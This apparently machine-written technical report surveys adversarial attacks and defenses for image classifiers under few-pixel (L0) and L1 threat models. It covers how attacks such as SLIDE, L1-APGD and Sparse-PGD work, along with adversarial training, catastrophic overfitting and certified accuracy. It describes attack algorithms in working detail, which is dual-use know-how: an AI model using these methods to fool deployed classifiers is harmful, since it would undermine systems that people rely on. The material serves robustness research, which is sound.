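# Defenses and certified robustness against sparse adversarial perturbations

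## Sparse perturbations and what counts as a defense

An image classifier is a program, nearly always a neural network today, that takes an image's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a change to those values, chosen so that the classifier returns a wrong label although a person would still give the right one. Most research concerns dense perturbations, which alter every pixel by an amount too small to notice. A sparse perturbation changes only a handful of pixels, but by as much as the image format allows. The changed pixels are usually visible but don't alter what the picture shows. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, give broken pixels in LED screens and stickers on road signs as physical examples.

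The first few-pixel attacks, around 2016, greedily picked the pixels to which the network's output was most sensitive. A year later, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) made the problem famous with *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, which used an evolutionary algorithm to find a single pixel to change. Changing one pixel could push 68.36% of their CIFAR-10 test images (small color photographs) and 16.04% of their ImageNet images (larger photographs) into at least one wrong class. By then, researchers had built their main defenses for dense perturbations, and these did not automatically protect against sparse ones. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) collects figures for attacks on images of handwritten digits. On the median image, an attack had to change 9 pixels to fool an undefended network, but only 4 to fool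 a network trained to resist dense perturbations.

### The two threat models

A threat model defines what the attacker may do. An image x has d pixels, each with three channels (red, green and blue). Each channel value lies between 0 and 1, so x is a list of 3d numbers. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x, where δᵢ denotes the three changes at pixel i and δᵢ,c denotes the change in channel c of that pixel.

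The L0 threat model limits how many pixels change:

$$S_0(x,k)=\{\,x+\delta \;:\; \#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\}\le k,\;\; 0\le x+\delta\le 1\,\}$$

The number k is the pixel budget. The L1 threat model limits the total amount of change instead:

$$S_1(x,\epsilon)=\{\,x+\delta \;:\; \textstyle\sum_{i,c}|\delta_{i,c}|\le \epsilon,\;\; 0\le x+\delta\le 1\,\}$$

Here ε is the L1 budget, which the attacker may concentrate on a few values or spread over many. Both definitions include the box constraint, which requires every altered value to remain a legal image value. In the L0 model, this constraint is the only limit on how far a chosen pixel can move. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed that earlier L1 attacks handled the constraint only approximately and could not reach parts of the allowed set, which made classifiers look more robust than they were.

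### Pixels or channel values

Papers on L0 attacks differ in what they count as one change. Levine and Feizi, like Zhong and Liu, count a pixel once, however many of its channels change. Others count each channel value separately. In a three-channel image, a budget of 24 lets an attacker change up to 72 values if pixels are counted, but only 24 if channel values are.

Attack results differ greatly depending on whether the limit counts pixels or channel values. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) ran one attack on one CIFAR-10 network under both limits. The network misclassified 85.7% of test images when the attack could change 24 pixels, and 63.4% when it could change 24 channel values. For a second network, trained against L1 perturbations, the figures were 81.0% and 38.3%. Croce and colleagues warn that the two threat models are not directly comparable. However,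 a guarantee for 24 pixels also covers 24 channel values, because changing 24 channel values alters at most 24 pixels. A guarantee for channel values must allow 72 changes to cover every 24-pixel change, because each pixel has three channels.

This report gives budgets in pixels, which sometimes requires converting a paper's figures. For example, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) gives a training budget of 360, which is 120 pixels times three channels, according to a footnote.

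### The shape of the sets

For a given choice of k pixels, the images that agree with x everywhere else form a box with 3k dimensions, one for each value the attacker may set. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the full L0 set as the union of these boxes over every choice of k pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so for k = 20 the set consists of about 5 × 10⁴¹ boxes of 60 dimensions each, all meeting at x, in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

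This union is not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. Suppose k = 1, and two copies of an image each have one pixel changed, the top-left in one and the bottom-right in the other. Their average has both pixels changed, each by half as much, which is more pixels than k allows. The L1 set is convex, because if two perturbations each have L1 norm at most ε, so does any point on the line between them. Its intersection with the box is also convex, since the box is convex.

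The L0 set is harder to search than a convex set. The standard attack on a neural network, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the network's loss, projects it back to the nearest allowed image, and repeats. This works well on a convex set. On the L0 set, projecting means keeping the k pixels with the largest changes and resetting the rest, so a small step often leaves the same k pixels selected. Zhong and Liu report that this version of PGD, called PGD₀, tends to get stuck in poor local solutions. In tests by Croce and colleagues on an ImageNet network with k = 50, PGD₀ raised the error to 87.0%, while a random search that used no gradients raised it to 98.2%.

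Besides the problem being non-convex, gradients are an unreliable guide because they predict the effect of small changes, and rewriting a pixel is not a small change. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the predicted and true effects of altering one more pixel partway through an attack. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine publicly available robust CIFAR-10 networks, and roughly zero (between −0.21 and 0.04) on five ImageNet networks. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes that finding the smallest number of pixels that fools a network is NP-hard in general, so there is no efficient exact method to use instead.

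Defenders face the same difficulties. If an attack fails on an L0 set, the classifier may be robust there, or the attack may have searched only a few of those 10⁴¹ boxes and missed the ones containing adversarial examples. Proving robustness is also difficult because most proof methods need a convex set and must first enclose the L0 set in one. The tightest choice is its convex hull.

### Converting one budget into the other

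Because of the box, no channel value can move by more than 1, so changing one pixel adds at most 3 to the L1 distance, and changing k pixels adds at most 3k. An L1 budget of 12 therefore covers every possible change of 4 pixels in any image.

An ℓ1 ball of radius 12 does not contain every change of 20 pixels, since such a change can have an ℓ1 norm of up to 60. This holds for every image. Each of a pixel's three color values can move by at least 0.5, so changing a pixel to its farthest color adds at least 1.5 to the norm, and doing this to 20 pixels adds at least 30. The most favorable case is a uniformly mid-gray image, for which the ball contains every change of 8 pixels but not every change of 9.

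Conversely, no small pixel budget covers every perturbation that an L1 budget allows. An attacker with an L1 budget of 12 can spread it evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifting each by about 0.004, roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier work in which a stronger L1 attack found successful non-sparse perturbations that an attack built on sparse steps had missed. An L1 guarantee of 12 therefore implies an L0 guarantee of 4 pixels, but an L0 guarantee of any ordinary size does not imply robustness to the full L1 budget of 12.

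### Datasets and usual budgets

CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 32 × 32 photographs, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes at the same size. ImageNet has a thousand classes, and researchers usually scale its images to 224 × 224. ImageNet-100 is a subset with a hundred of those classes. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs. MNIST contains 28 × 28 grayscale images of handwritten digits, so each pixel has only one channel value. The test budgets below come from Zhong and Liu and from Zhong and colleagues.

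| Dataset | Pixels per image | Pixel budget k | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 20 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 10 | 1.0% |
| GTSRB at 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 12 | 1.2% |
| GTSRB at 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 600 | 1.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | 50,176 | 200 | 0.4% |

Full ImageNet has no settled budget. Croce and colleagues use 50 and 150 pixels, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* uses 20, 50 and 100. The common budget for L1 attacks on CIFAR-10 is 12. These budgets are conventions for comparing results, and nobody derived them from what a real attacker could do.

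### Training against an attack

The oldest defense still in wide use is adversarial training, which means training the network on images that an attack has already altered. It is an attempt to solve a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\max_{x_i+\delta_i\,\in\,S(x_i)}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta,\,x_i+\delta_i)$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, N for the number of training images, and S for whichever of the two sets applies. The loss 𝓛 grows as the output moves away from the correct label. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most for the current weights. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. In practice the two steps alternate, with a new attack on every small batch of images. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so training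 uses the perturbations that a fast attack finds, and the network learns to resist those.

The model also learns to resist only the kind of perturbation in S. The usual dense budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for L∞, which caps the change in each value, and 0.5 for L2, which caps the square root of the summed squared changes. Pushing one pixel to its farthest color changes every channel by at least 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ cap, and has an L2 norm of at least 0.87. Even one such change exceeds both budgets, so training with either budget never produces it. An L1 budget of 12 does allow full changes to four pixels.

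Measurements by Zhong and Liu partly fit this picture. Under a strong 20-pixel attack, their four L∞-trained networks correctly classified 5.3% to 6.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, four L2-trained networks 4.9% to 14.1%, and two L1-trained networks about 17%. An undefended network scored zero, and their best network trained against few-pixel (L0) attacks reached 61.7%. L1 training therefore did slightly better than the best L2-trained network, but much worse than training directly against L0 attacks.

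### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Measures of robustness count only correct answers, because a classifier that gives every image the same label is useless even though no attack can change its output. The ideal measure is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. This share can almost never be computed for few-pixel attacks, so researchers report a lower bound and an upper bound on it instead.

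Robust accuracy is the share of test images still classified correctly after a stated attack. Certified accuracy is the share classified correctly with a proof that no attack within the budget changes the answer. Robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy against the worst attack within the budget, because a stronger attack could cause more errors, and certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a better proof method could certify more images.

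Suppose there are ten test images and k = 4. The classifier labels nine correctly without perturbation. An attack breaks two of the nine, so robust accuracy is 70%. A proof method certifies four of the remaining seven, so certified accuracy is 40%. Any of the other three could have an adversarial version that the attack missed, so true robustness could be 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%, and the exact value cannot be determined from these two measurements alone.

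How loose the upper bound is depends on the attack. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) used PGD₀ for adversarial training and found the resulting CIFAR-10 network more than three times as resistant to L0 attacks as networks trained in other ways. When Zhong and Liu trained a network the same way, it had 56.0% robust accuracy against PGD₀ at k = 20, but 2.4% against sparse-AutoAttack, their ensemble of three attacks. Their own best training method has held up far better, though its measured robust accuracy also varies with the attack. In *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a single network trained with that method scores 61.3% under the ensemble, 58.0% under a newer attack, and 56.3% if an image counts as broken when either succeeds.

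Researchers often summarize certificates by the median certified radius, the largest budget at which certified accuracy is still at least 50%. An image that the classifier gets wrong without any perturbation counts as a failure at every budget. Levine and Feizi give an example with five images, two of them misclassified and the others certified to 1, 2 and 3 pixels. Three of the five images (60%) are certified at a budget of 1, but only two (40%) at a budget of 2, so the median is 1.

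On MNIST, their own defense has a median certified radius of 8 pixels. Each certificate holds with at least 95% probability rather than certainty, because the method relies on random sampling. They tested the defense on 275 images with one black-box attack, which sees the classifier's outputs but not its weights. The attack needed to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, and they also counted it as a success when the classifier declined to answer. The true median number of pixels needed to defeat the defense is therefore probably between 9 and 31, a wide range for one of the easiest datasets in the field.

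## Adversarial training against L1 attacks and why it becomes unstable

Adversarial training depends on the attack in its inner loop, and an effective one is hard to build under an L1 budget. Standard PGD changes far too few values per step, even though the convexity of the allowed set suggests it should work about as well as it does for L∞ and L2. Training with one early fix produced a network that resisted the training attack but failed completely against a stronger one.

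### The steepest step changes one value

PGD takes its direction from the gradient g of the loss, a list of 3d numbers that give the effect of a small change to each channel value. A small step v raises the loss by about Σ gᵢvᵢ, so the steepest direction is the solution of

$$\max_{\|v\|\le 1}\ \sum_i g_i v_i$$

The solution depends on which norm limits the length of v. Under L∞, each value can move by the full amount regardless of the others, so they all do, in the direction of their gradients' signs. Under L2, each value moves in proportion to its gradient. Under L1, a unit of movement uses the same amount of the limit whichever value moves, so the whole step goes to the value whose gradient has the largest magnitude.

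Ten such steps change at most ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Each value can move by at most 1, so the total L1 change is at most 10, below a budget of 12.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, therefore spread each step over a fixed fraction of the values. Their attack, Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE), repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image, and ignore any value that already sits at 0 or 1 and whose gradient points out of the valid range.
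2. Select the values with the largest gradients, by default 1% of them on CIFAR-10, which is 31 values.
3. Move all the selected values by the same amount, each in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project the total change back onto the L1 ball.

With Croce and Hein's settings for a budget of 12, the 31 moves total 3.06, or about 0.1 each. Tramèr and Boneh found SLIDE competitive with EAD, a much slower optimization attack, and SLIDE was fast enough to run inside a training loop.

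In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) avoided the projection by using the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which finds the point in the allowed set where a linear approximation of the loss is highest and moves part of the way towards it. Tramèr and Boneh report that SLIDE outperformed a Frank-Wolfe attack from an earlier paper by the same group.

### How ignoring the box wastes budget

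SLIDE uses the L1 ball as the allowed set and enforces the box constraint by clipping. The drawback appears in a three-value image x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.2) with an L1 budget of 1 and a loss gradient of (3, 2, 1), where raising any value raises the loss.

The steepest L1 step puts the whole budget of 1.0 on the first value, raising it from 0.9 to 1.9. Clipping brings it back to 1.0, so the attack uses only 0.1 of its budget and the predicted rise in the loss is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. An attack that accounts for the box constraint raises the first value by 0.1 and the second by 0.8, which takes both to 1.0, and then raises the third by the remaining 0.1. Its predicted rise is 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 2.0, more than six times as much.

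Croce and Hein proved that, in general, the steepest step changes the values in order of gradient size, largest first, and pushes each one to its limit until the budget runs out. This step is therefore less sparse than the L1 ball alone suggests. If pixel values are uniformly random, a value has on average 0.5 of room in the direction the attacker pushes it, so using up a budget of 12 takes about 24 values (the exact expectation is 24.7). SLIDE's choice of 31 is thus reasonable on average, though the right number depends on the image and the gradient.

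The projection wastes budget in the same way. Suppose an update moves the three values to (1.9, 0.9, 0.7), which changes them by (1.0, 0.7, 0.5), a total of 2.2. Projecting onto the L1 ball subtracts the same amount, here 0.4, from every change to bring the total down to 1, which leaves (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Clipping then cuts the first change to 0.1, so the final perturbation (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) uses only half of the budget.

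The exact projection takes both limits into account at once:

$$|\delta_i|=\max\bigl(0,\ \min(|u_i-x_i|-\lambda,\ r_i)\bigr),\qquad \sum_i|\delta_i|=\epsilon$$

Here u is the point to project, rᵢ is the room that value i has left in its direction of change, and λ is the common amount to subtract. If the changes already fit the budget after they are limited to the box, λ is 0. In the example λ is 0.15, and the result is (0.1, 0.55, 0.35), which uses the whole budget and lies closer to u. Finding λ requires sorting the values, so the running time grows as d log d, the same as for the ordinary L1 projection.

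Croce and Hein proved that project-then-clip never uses more of the budget than the exact projection, and under mild conditions uses less. In their simulations, the difference was large when an update changed fewer than 50 values, and SLIDE's updates change 31. Replacing SLIDE's projection with the exact one made the attack slightly stronger.

### L1-APGD

A fixed fraction is also a compromise between speed and precision. Steps of about 25 values match the theory, but a search with only ten or a hundred steps makes slow progress with them. L1-APGD, Croce and Hein's attack, starts with broad steps and narrows them:

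- The first updates change 20% of all values, about 614 on CIFAR-10.
- At regular checkpoints, every 4% of the planned steps, the attack counts how many values differ from the original in the best perturbation so far. Later updates change that number divided by 1.5.
- The step length starts at the full budget. If the count has shrunk by less than 5% since the last checkpoint, the attack divides the step length by 1.5, down to a floor of a tenth of the budget. Otherwise it resets the step length to the full budget and restarts from the best perturbation.

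The algorithm doesn't fix the final sparsity, but its last updates changed around 24 values on average at a budget of 12, roughly what the theory predicts. For testing, Croce and Hein also start the attack in a ball with three times the allowed radius, then shrink it to twice the allowed radius and finally to the allowed radius itself. They do this because the best perturbations lie on the edges of the allowed ball and are easier to approach from outside.

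With 100 steps each, L1-APGD beat SLIDE on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 networks. On one L2-trained network, robust accuracy was 32.3% under SLIDE and 27.1% under L1-APGD. The exception was a defense that masks its gradients, where a black-box attack did better than either. SLIDE's best fraction was 1% on eight of the networks, 3% on three and 0.1% on one, but even with the best of five settings, it did worse than L1-APGD on the same 11 networks.

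### Training collapses with ten-step SLIDE

Before 2021, training a network against L1 attacks alone had mostly failed. Croce and Hein cite a report by Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) that PGD training at a budget of 12 gave a CIFAR-10 network that was less than 8% robust, because the network had learned to obscure its gradients.

Croce and Hein reproduced the failure by training a network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 12, using ten steps of SLIDE with the usual 1% of values. Throughout training, they tested it with both this attack and 100 steps of L1-APGD. The network was robust to both at first. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under L1-APGD dropped to nearly zero on both training and test images. It remained very robust to ten-step SLIDE, so monitoring only the training attack would not have revealed the failure.

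Adversarial training against L1 attacks can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model resists the attack it trains on but fails against stronger ones. Researchers had already seen this in L∞ training with single-step attacks, where the usual fix is to use more steps. In L1 training, it occurred even with ten-step attacks.

Two changes prevented the collapse. When Croce and Hein let SLIDE change 5% of the values per step instead of 1%, training stayed stable, but final robustness was only around 50%. They attribute this to the weaker attack, since SLIDE usually finds fewer adversarial examples when it changes a larger fraction of the values. The second change was training with ten steps of L1-APGD, starting at 5% of the values. This network stayed robust to the 100-step attack throughout training and ended at 59.7% robustness.

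The 59.7% comes from a demanding test in which an image counted as robust only if it survived all five of the older attacks used, run with many restarts or iterations. Croce and Hein ran the test on 1,000 test images at a budget of 12. The network was a PreAct ResNet-18, a fairly small standard architecture, which they trained for 100 epochs and which classifies 87.1% of unperturbed images correctly. Their own ensemble, L1-AutoAttack, includes L1-APGD but was slightly weaker here than the older attacks combined, leaving 60.3% accuracy. Croce and Hein read this as slight overfitting to L1-APGD. They do not state which attack produced the 50% figure for SLIDE at 5%, so the size of that gap is less certain than whether training collapses.

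They had no firm explanation for the collapse, but hypothesized that SLIDE produces perturbations of nearly constant sparsity, so the network never trains on perturbations from the rest of the allowed set. Ten steps that each change 31 values can change at most 310 values, about a tenth of the image, and usually change fewer because some values are selected more than once. L1-APGD instead adapts the sparsity to each image.

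### Overfitting to sparse perturbations

Jiang, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (2023), traced the instability to how the attacks update the perturbation. SLIDE and similar attacks use a form of coordinate ascent that updates only the K values with the largest gradients. Jiang and colleagues found that this creates a strong bias towards sparse perturbations, so the network overfits to them and becomes vulnerable to denser ones.

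Other measurements support this account. Dense L1 attacks are effective. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) found that attacks on undefended networks keep a median of 97% of their success when no value may move by more than 32/255. Networks trained only on few-pixel changes also have almost no L1 robustness. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested two such networks from Zhong and Liu at an L1 budget of 12 and measured robust accuracies of 0.0% and 0.2%. Zhong and Liu built these networks to withstand full changes to more pixels than that budget allows, so the successful perturbations were presumably much more spread out.

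However, coordinate ascent can't be the whole cause, because L1-APGD also changes only the values with the largest gradients, and training with it did not collapse. A narrow range of sparsity combined with coordinate steps fits both results better.

The remedy that Jiang and colleagues propose, Fast-EG-L1 (EG for Euclidean geometry), takes the steepest step of L2 and keeps the budget of L1:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon_{\text{train}}}\!\left(\delta+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

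Π is the projection onto the L1 ball of radius ε_train, and α is the step length, set to √ε. With the gradient (3, 2, 1) and a step length of 1, the update is (0.80, 0.53, 0.27), whereas plain L1 ascent would give (1, 0, 0). On a real image, the projection then shrinks every change by the same amount and sets the small ones to zero. The resulting perturbation is therefore dense when the gradient is evenly spread and sparse when a few values dominate, and a single training batch can contain both kinds.

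Fast-EG-L1 takes one step per image, so it needs much less computation than L1-APGD. The table lists robust accuracy under AutoAttack and training time in hours. The last three entries are fast training methods from work on other norms. NuAT adds a penalty that smooths the network's output, N-FGSM adds strong noise before a single gradient step, and FGSM-RS takes a single step from a random start.

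| Training method | CIFAR-10, budget 12 | Hours | CIFAR-100, budget 6 | Hours | ImageNet-100, budget 72 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1-APGD | 55.8% | 2.58 | 42.2% | 2.58 | – | – |
| Fast-EG-L1 | 50.3% | 0.67 | 38.0% | 0.67 | 46.7% | 22.1 |
| NuAT | 48.4% | 1.01 | 36.5% | 1.01 | 45.8% | 29.2 |
| N-FGSM | 44.2% | 0.65 | 35.8% | 0.66 | 30.3% | 23.5 |
| FGSM-RS | 36.3% | 0.76 | 33.2% | 0.71 | 36.6% | 22.1 |

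On CIFAR-10, Fast-EG-L1 trains stably in about a quarter of the time that multi-step L1-APGD training takes, but its robustness is 5.5 percentage points lower. It is only around one to two points more robust than NuAT, but NuAT takes longer to train.

Robust accuracy depends heavily on the training budget. These results use ε_train = 2ε, twice the test budget. When Jiang and colleagues trained at the test budget of 12 instead, CIFAR-10 robust accuracy fell to 38.2%, and accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 76.1% to 69.7%. Training budgets between 1.5 and 3 times the test budget all gave robust accuracy between 48% and 50.3%. One likely reason is that a single step followed by a projection poorly approximates the worst case at a given budget, and a larger budget partly compensates.

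Fast adversarial training can also collapse under a pixel budget, but this needs a different remedy. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training against l0 Bounded Perturbations*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found that fast training methods from other norms do not properly fix the problem.

### Training against several norms at once

Before L1-APGD, the most L1-robust networks came from training against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. The diagnosis by Jiang and colleagues suggests this worked because L2 and L∞ attacks supply dense perturbations, which L1 attacks made of coordinate steps lack.

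Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of combining attacks. The "max" strategy runs every attack on each training image and trains on whichever perturbation gives the highest loss. The "avg" strategy trains on all the perturbations. Both multiply the computation in the inner loop by the number of norms.

They tested the strategies on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 4/255 and an L1 budget of about 7.8. Networks trained and attacked under the same single norm reached 71.0% accuracy for L∞ and 66.2% for L1. If the norms did not conflict, one network could have kept 66.2% accuracy when the attacker chooses the worse norm for each image. On this test, the "max" network reached 61.1%, the "avg" network 59.4%, the L1-trained network 53.1%, and the L∞-trained network 16.4%. An attack that mixed both kinds of perturbation in one image lowered the "max" network's accuracy slightly further, to 58.0%.

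Some conflict between L1 and L∞ robustness is unavoidable in at least one simple problem. Tramèr and Boneh consider inputs with a label y of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals y, and many weak features, each noisy with mean ηy for some tiny η.

- An L∞ attacker with a budget of 2η can shift every weak feature so that its average becomes −ηy, but can barely move the strong feature.
- An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can barely move the sum of the weak ones.

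After the L∞ attack, an input of class +1 has a strong feature that usually indicates +1 and weak features that indicate −1. An input of class −1 has exactly the same distribution after the L1 attack, so no classifier can distinguish the two. Averaged over both attacks, every classifier errs at least half the time, so none does better than always answering +1. Tramèr and Boneh caution that such distributions are far simpler than real images, and the five-point loss on CIFAR-10 is much milder than this result.

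Adversarial training failed in a different way on MNIST. A network trained on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together appeared robust to gradient attacks in all three norms, but it classified only about half of the images correctly under attacks that use no gradients. Its first layer had learned to ignore any value below the L∞ budget of 0.3, which works well against L∞ attacks because most MNIST pixels are black. An L1 attacker can easily raise one pixel past that threshold, but gradient attacks miss this change because the gradient below the threshold is zero.

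Because of the same trick, a purely L∞-trained network had a lower loss against gradient-based L1 attacks than the network trained on those attacks, although its true L1 robustness was much worse. A low loss on the L1 training objective is therefore poor evidence of L1 robustness, even without a sudden collapse.

Maini, Wong and Kolter combined the attacks within each iteration. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) computes one candidate step per norm, projects each onto its own ball, and continues from the candidate with the highest loss. They reported an L1 robust accuracy of 53.0% at a budget of 12 for MSD, and 54.0% for a network trained on all the attacks with the "avg" strategy. Croce and Hein re-tested both with L1-AutoAttack and found 46.5% and 46.8% respectively. The best multi-norm network in their comparison, from Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2021), reached 51.9%, over eight points below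 Croce and Hein's own network, which was trained on L1 attacks alone.

Later work has concentrated on reducing the computation required and the conflict between norms. Croce and Hein later showed that a few epochs of fine-tuning can turn a network trained for one norm into one that resists all three. They alternate between L1 and L∞ attacks and leave out L2, because robustness to L1 and L∞ largely brings robustness to L2. RAMP, from Jiang and Singh, penalizes the network for giving different outputs on two attacked versions of the same image, one for each of two conflicting norms. *S2O* (2026) combines RAMP with a regularizer based on the statistics of the network's weights. The combination achieved the best accuracy so far against the worst of the three norms, with an L1 budget of 12 and two settings of the L2 and L∞ budgets.

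### L1 results in 2026

In the most recent broad comparison, Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 20 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 test images per norm. The table shows four of these networks. The two from Rade share an architecture but differ in the norm used for training.

| Network | Trained against | L1, budget 12 | L2, budget 0.5 | L∞, budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
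| Jiang and colleagues | L1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Maini and colleagues | L1, L2 and L∞ | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |
| Rade | L2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| Rade | L∞ | 5.3% | 65.7% | 57.6% |

The L1-trained network from Jiang and colleagues had the highest L1 robustness of the 20 networks. It also did at least as well as the older multi-norm network under every norm in the table, so including L2 and L∞ attacks in training gave that older network no visible advantage. Compared with the L∞-trained network, its L∞ robustness was 22 points lower and its L1 robustness almost 47 points higher. The networks differ in more than their training norm, so these gaps are only a rough guide to the effects of each kind of training.

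The L1 ranking does not depend much on the budget. Scionis and colleagues also measured the area under each network's curve of robust accuracy against budget, as a percentage of the area for an ideal that uses the best of the 20 networks for each image. The L1-trained network scored 81.9%, and the next best scored 64.1%.

Croce and Hein's 2021 network, which was not among the 20, reached 60.3% accuracy under L1-AutoAttack at the same budget. That is more than eight points above the best of the 20, although the two tests may have used different images. No public leaderboard shows whether a later network has done better, because RobustBench, the standard one, ranks networks only under L2 and L∞.

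## Adversarial training against few-pixel attacks

Adversarial training under a pixel budget needs an attack that is strong after only a few steps. This rules out Sparse-RS, a gradient-free random search that is among the strongest few-pixel attacks when it runs for thousands of iterations. Zhong and Liu gained almost nothing from training with 20 iterations of it. The other attacks used for training all use gradients.

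### Why PGD₀ gets stuck

*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* showed how to compute PGD₀'s projection onto the L0 set exactly. If z is the image after a gradient step, the projection first clips every value of z to the valid range, which gives z*. It then computes a gain for each pixel:

$$\phi_i=\|z_i-x_i\|^2-\|z_i-z_i^*\|^2$$

The gain is how much closer the result gets to z if pixel i may change. The k pixels with the largest gains keep their clipped values, and all others return to their original colors.

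The projection after each step causes the problem because it erases the progress of every pixel outside the top k. For example, consider a grayscale image with k = 1, where pixel A has already changed by 0.5 and each step would add 0.05 to A and 0.2 to pixel B. After the first step, the projection keeps A at 0.55 and resets B to zero. This repeats at every step, so B is never selected, although without the resets it would overtake A after four steps, by 0.8 to 0.7. A step four times as long would select B immediately, but the choice of pixels would then depend on a single gradient, which approximates the effect of large changes poorly.

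Training on PGD₀ therefore covers only a narrow selection of the changes an attacker could make. The original experiment did not show how much this matters. A CIFAR-10 network trained on ten steps of PGD₀ with k = 20 and tested at k = 10 kept 54.8% accuracy under PGD₀ and 46.0% under CornerSearch, a black-box attack that tries extreme colors at every pixel and combines the most effective ones. Zhong and Liu later trained a network on PGD₀ for a budget of 10 pixels, and it kept only 15.1% accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). In the same test, four networks trained on dense L∞ perturbations kept between 22.6% and 25.0%.

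### How Sparse-PGD works

Sparse-PGD (sPGD), the attack that Zhong and Liu built to replace PGD₀, separates the question of which pixels to change from the question of what colors to give them. It writes the perturbation as a product:

$$\delta_{i,c}=m_i\,p_{i,c}$$

Here p holds a proposed change for every channel value in the image, and m is a binary mask with a 1 for each of the k pixels to change and a 0 for the rest. Only the box constraint limits p, so ordinary gradient steps work well on it. The mask is harder, because a small step cannot turn a 0 into a 1. sPGD therefore gives each pixel a continuous score sᵢ and derives the mask from the scores. Each iteration has four steps:

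1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ. It has an entry for every channel value, including those at pixels that the mask leaves out.
2. Move the proposed changes by α = 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and clip them to the valid range. At most four such steps take a value from one end of its range to the other.
3. Move the scores by a step of length β in the direction h, where

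$$h_i=\sigma'(s_i)\sum_c g_{i,c}\,p_{i,c}$$

4. Set the mask to 1 at the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 everywhere else.

The sum in step 3 uses the gradient to estimate how much the loss would rise if pixel i took on its full proposed change. The factor σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It replaces the derivative of step 4, which is useless for optimization because the mask stays constant until two scores swap places and then jumps.

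Pixels outside the mask keep their scores from one iteration to the next. In the example above, B's score would keep rising until it passed A's.

The attack can still get stuck because the scores can change for many iterations without changing which k are highest. If the mask stays the same for three consecutive iterations and the attack has not succeeded, sPGD draws new random scores but keeps the proposed changes.

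Zhong and Liu measured what each part of the attack contributes by testing it on an L1-trained CIFAR-10 network with k = 20. PGD₀ without restarts left 49.4% of the images correctly classified. Splitting the perturbation into values and a mask weakened the attack, leaving 58.0% correctly classified. Adding the continuous scores reduced this to 33.9%, and adding random restarts reduced it further to 18.1%.

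Step 2 comes in two versions. The projected gradient multiplies g by the mask, so only the k selected pixels update their proposed colors. The unprojected gradient multiplies g by σ(sᵢ). Because this factor is always positive and the step uses only the sign, every pixel's proposed color changes. A pixel that later enters the mask then already has a color based on recent gradients, rather than an old or random one. Zhong and Liu describe the projected version as better at refining the current choice of pixels and the unprojected version as better at exploring new ones. At k = 20, the projected version was the stronger attack on all four L∞-trained networks, while the unprojected version was slightly stronger on three of the four L2-trained ones.

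### Changes for training

sPGD runs for 10,000 iterations in testing but only 20 in training, and Zhong and Liu changed three other settings to suit the shorter run. The table gives the robust accuracy of the resulting CIFAR-10 networks under sAA at k = 20. Each row varies one setting and keeps the others at their best values.

| Setting | Values tried and robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gradient type | projected 41.5%, unprojected 39.4%, switching every five epochs 51.5%, random for each batch **61.7%** |
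| Pixel budget in training | 20: 34.0%, 40: 39.7%, 80: 54.5%, 120: **61.7%**, 160: 60.2%, 200: 55.5% |
| Unchanged iterations before a restart | 3: 51.7%, 10: **61.7%**, 20: 60.0% |

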